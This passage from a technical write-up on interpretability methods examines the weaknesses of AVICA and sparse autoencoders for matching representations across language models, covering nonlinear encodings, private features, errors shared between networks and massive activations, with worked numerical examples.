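The same linear map therefore converts one model's final activations into the other's for every text. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) states this as a theorem. Nelson and colleagues note that for models of different widths, a similar result holds on a linear subspace.

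The theorem covers only the last layer and requires identical probabilities, which separately trained models don't have. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows that even in deep linear networks, the hidden activations can change continuously while the output stays the same. For example, one network might carry information that its later layers don't use, while another discards it. No linear map could then recover it from the second network.

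Zhou and Klindt identify another obstacle in networks with too few dimensions. They study networks that learn to predict labels whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of hidden variables. If the network has at least as many dimensions as those probabilities depend on, the part of its optimal representation that affects the output is linear in the hidden variables. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In a simulation that needed eight dimensions, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones at two, four and six dimensions, but not at eight or ten. The theorem for too few dimensions assumes that the hidden variables fill a region of space, so it doesn't directly cover strictly sparse features.

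AVICA would treat nonlinear differences between networks as noise. Suppose one network encodes a Gaussian variable s with mean zero and another encodes s³. Each value determines the other, but their Pearson correlation is only 0.77. Matching SAE latents by Pearson correlation would also understate this relationship, whereas their rank correlation would be exactly 1.

### Private features as noise

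AVICA treats every deviation from a shared source as Gaussian noise, even if it comes from a feature that only one network has. Suppose network 1's estimate of a source usually has a noise variance of 0.1, but on 1% of inputs a private feature that the unmixing matrix can't remove adds 10 to the estimate. The total noise variance is then 1.09.

If network 2 has a noise variance of 0.5, AVICA gives network 1 a weight of 0.31. On the 99% of inputs where the private feature is inactive, the ideal weight would be 0.83. On the other 1%, even a weight of 0.31 lets the private feature shift the estimate by about three times the source's standard deviation.

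ShIndICA models private sources directly (see Case 1), but it has no noise weights. A noise model with heavier tails could reduce a network's influence only on the inputs where that network deviates strongly, but it would lose AVICA's simple formulas. An SAE trained on one network can represent a private feature with its own latent, though joint dictionaries may miss that feature.

### Errors that several networks share

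Noise weights work only if the networks' deviations are independent, but networks trained on the same data may share mistakes. For example, if networks 1 and 2 learned French from web pages that mixed it with Occitan, a related language, while network 3 learned from cleaner text, networks 1 and 2 might both respond to Occitan as if it were French.

Suppose the true source has variance 1, as does each network's deviation from it. The deviations of networks 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, so the covariance between their readings is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. AVICA attributes all of this covariance to the source. If it were fitted to only these two networks, it would estimate a noise variance of 0.2/1.8 = 0.11 for each, instead of 1.

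Adding network 3, whose deviation is independent, doesn't solve the problem. Its readings have a covariance of 1 with those of each of the other two networks. Let aᵢ be the size of the fitted source in network i's readings. Matching all three covariances requires a₁a₂ = 1.8 and a₁a₃ = a₂a₃ = 1, so a₁² = a₂² = 1.8 and a₃² = 0.56. Each reading has a total variance of 2, so the estimated noise variance is (2 − aᵢ²)/aᵢ².

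| Network | True noise variance | Estimated noise variance | AVICA's weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.60 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

Network 3 provides the only independent evidence, but AVICA gives it almost no weight. The fitted model implies that the weighted average has a correlation of 0.97 with the source, but the actual correlation is 0.74. A plain average of the correctly scaled readings would give 0.81, and the best weights would give 0.82.

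The response to Occitan is a shared feature of networks 1 and 2, but it is an error in an estimate of what all three networks share. A joint SAE could also learn the combined feature as one latent, although SharedSAE weights the networks equally and so would not discount network 3 in this way.

Three networks are too few to detect the problem from covariances, because the model can match all three exactly. With four networks, independent deviations require

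c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃

where cᵢⱼ is the covariance between the readings of networks i and j. If the fourth network in the example has independent deviations, the three products are 1.8, 1 and 1, which reveals the problem. Closely related models, such as a base model and its chat version, should count as one view or at least not outnumber independent ones.

Successive layers of one network also share deviations (see Case 7). If one layer has a deviation of variance 1 and the next keeps it and adds an independent deviation of variance 0.25, their total deviations correlate at 0.89. Such effects can persist across layers. In language models, early layers can write extremely large values into a few dimensions. Delisle and Tan found that in Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component, which these values dominate, accounts for 93% to 94% of the variance at both layer 3 and layer 12.

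### Massive activations

These extreme values, called massive activations, can also make SAEs less reproducible. In GPT-2's middle layer, 97% of the variance lies along the first principal component. A TopK SAE can reproduce this component with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. The loss favors neither solution, so SAEs with different seeds use different sets of latents.

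Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the language model's predictions. In the five most affected models, only 5% to 11% of the top 50 latents recurred in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents. Removing the first principal component before training raised the share of the top 50 that recurred to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. In GPT-2, penalizing the size of the latents' activations also raised this share, from 6.4% to 94.9%, because a single well-aligned latent needs less total activation than several poorly aligned ones.

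The share of all latents that recurred stayed between 44% and 68% after the first component was removed, so massive activations don't explain most of the instability in Case 6. Massive activations also affect crosscoders. For four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, removing the component from both inputs raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 3–4% to 83–93%. Normalizing each input didn't produce a comparable increase.

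Massive activations can also make reconstruction scores misleading. SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. Delisle and Tan found that the first component accounted for at least 70% of the variance in the middle layer of every model they tested, including Pythia-70M. A single direction may therefore account for part of McCann's score for reconstructing rotated activations from other copies of Pythia-70M with an SAE (see Case 2).

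ICA is less vulnerable to this imbalance because whitening gives every direction the same variance. Before whitening, the first component's standard deviation in GPT-2 is about 157 times that of a typical other direction, and afterwards the two are equal. Whitening also helped SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, reducing the error outside the first component by 39.4%, compared with 37.6% when Delisle and Tan removed the component instead. But whitening increased the total error to 2.4 times its original value, whereas removing the component lowered it.

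Whitening doesn't remove the outlying tokens. If they also have extreme values in other directions, a few of them can determine the variance and tails in those directions. Row normalization limits their influence but has a drawback described in Case 3.

If the outliers occur at the same tokens in every network, AVICA could find an almost noiseless shared source that only marks those tokens, whereas outliers at different tokens would appear as very large, non-Gaussian noise. Delisle and Tan's results suggest that the locations differ between models. Leaving out the first token of each text lowered the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Dropping first tokens would therefore not be enough when comparing these two models. It would be better to remove the first component from each network before fitting AVICA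 and analyze it separately.
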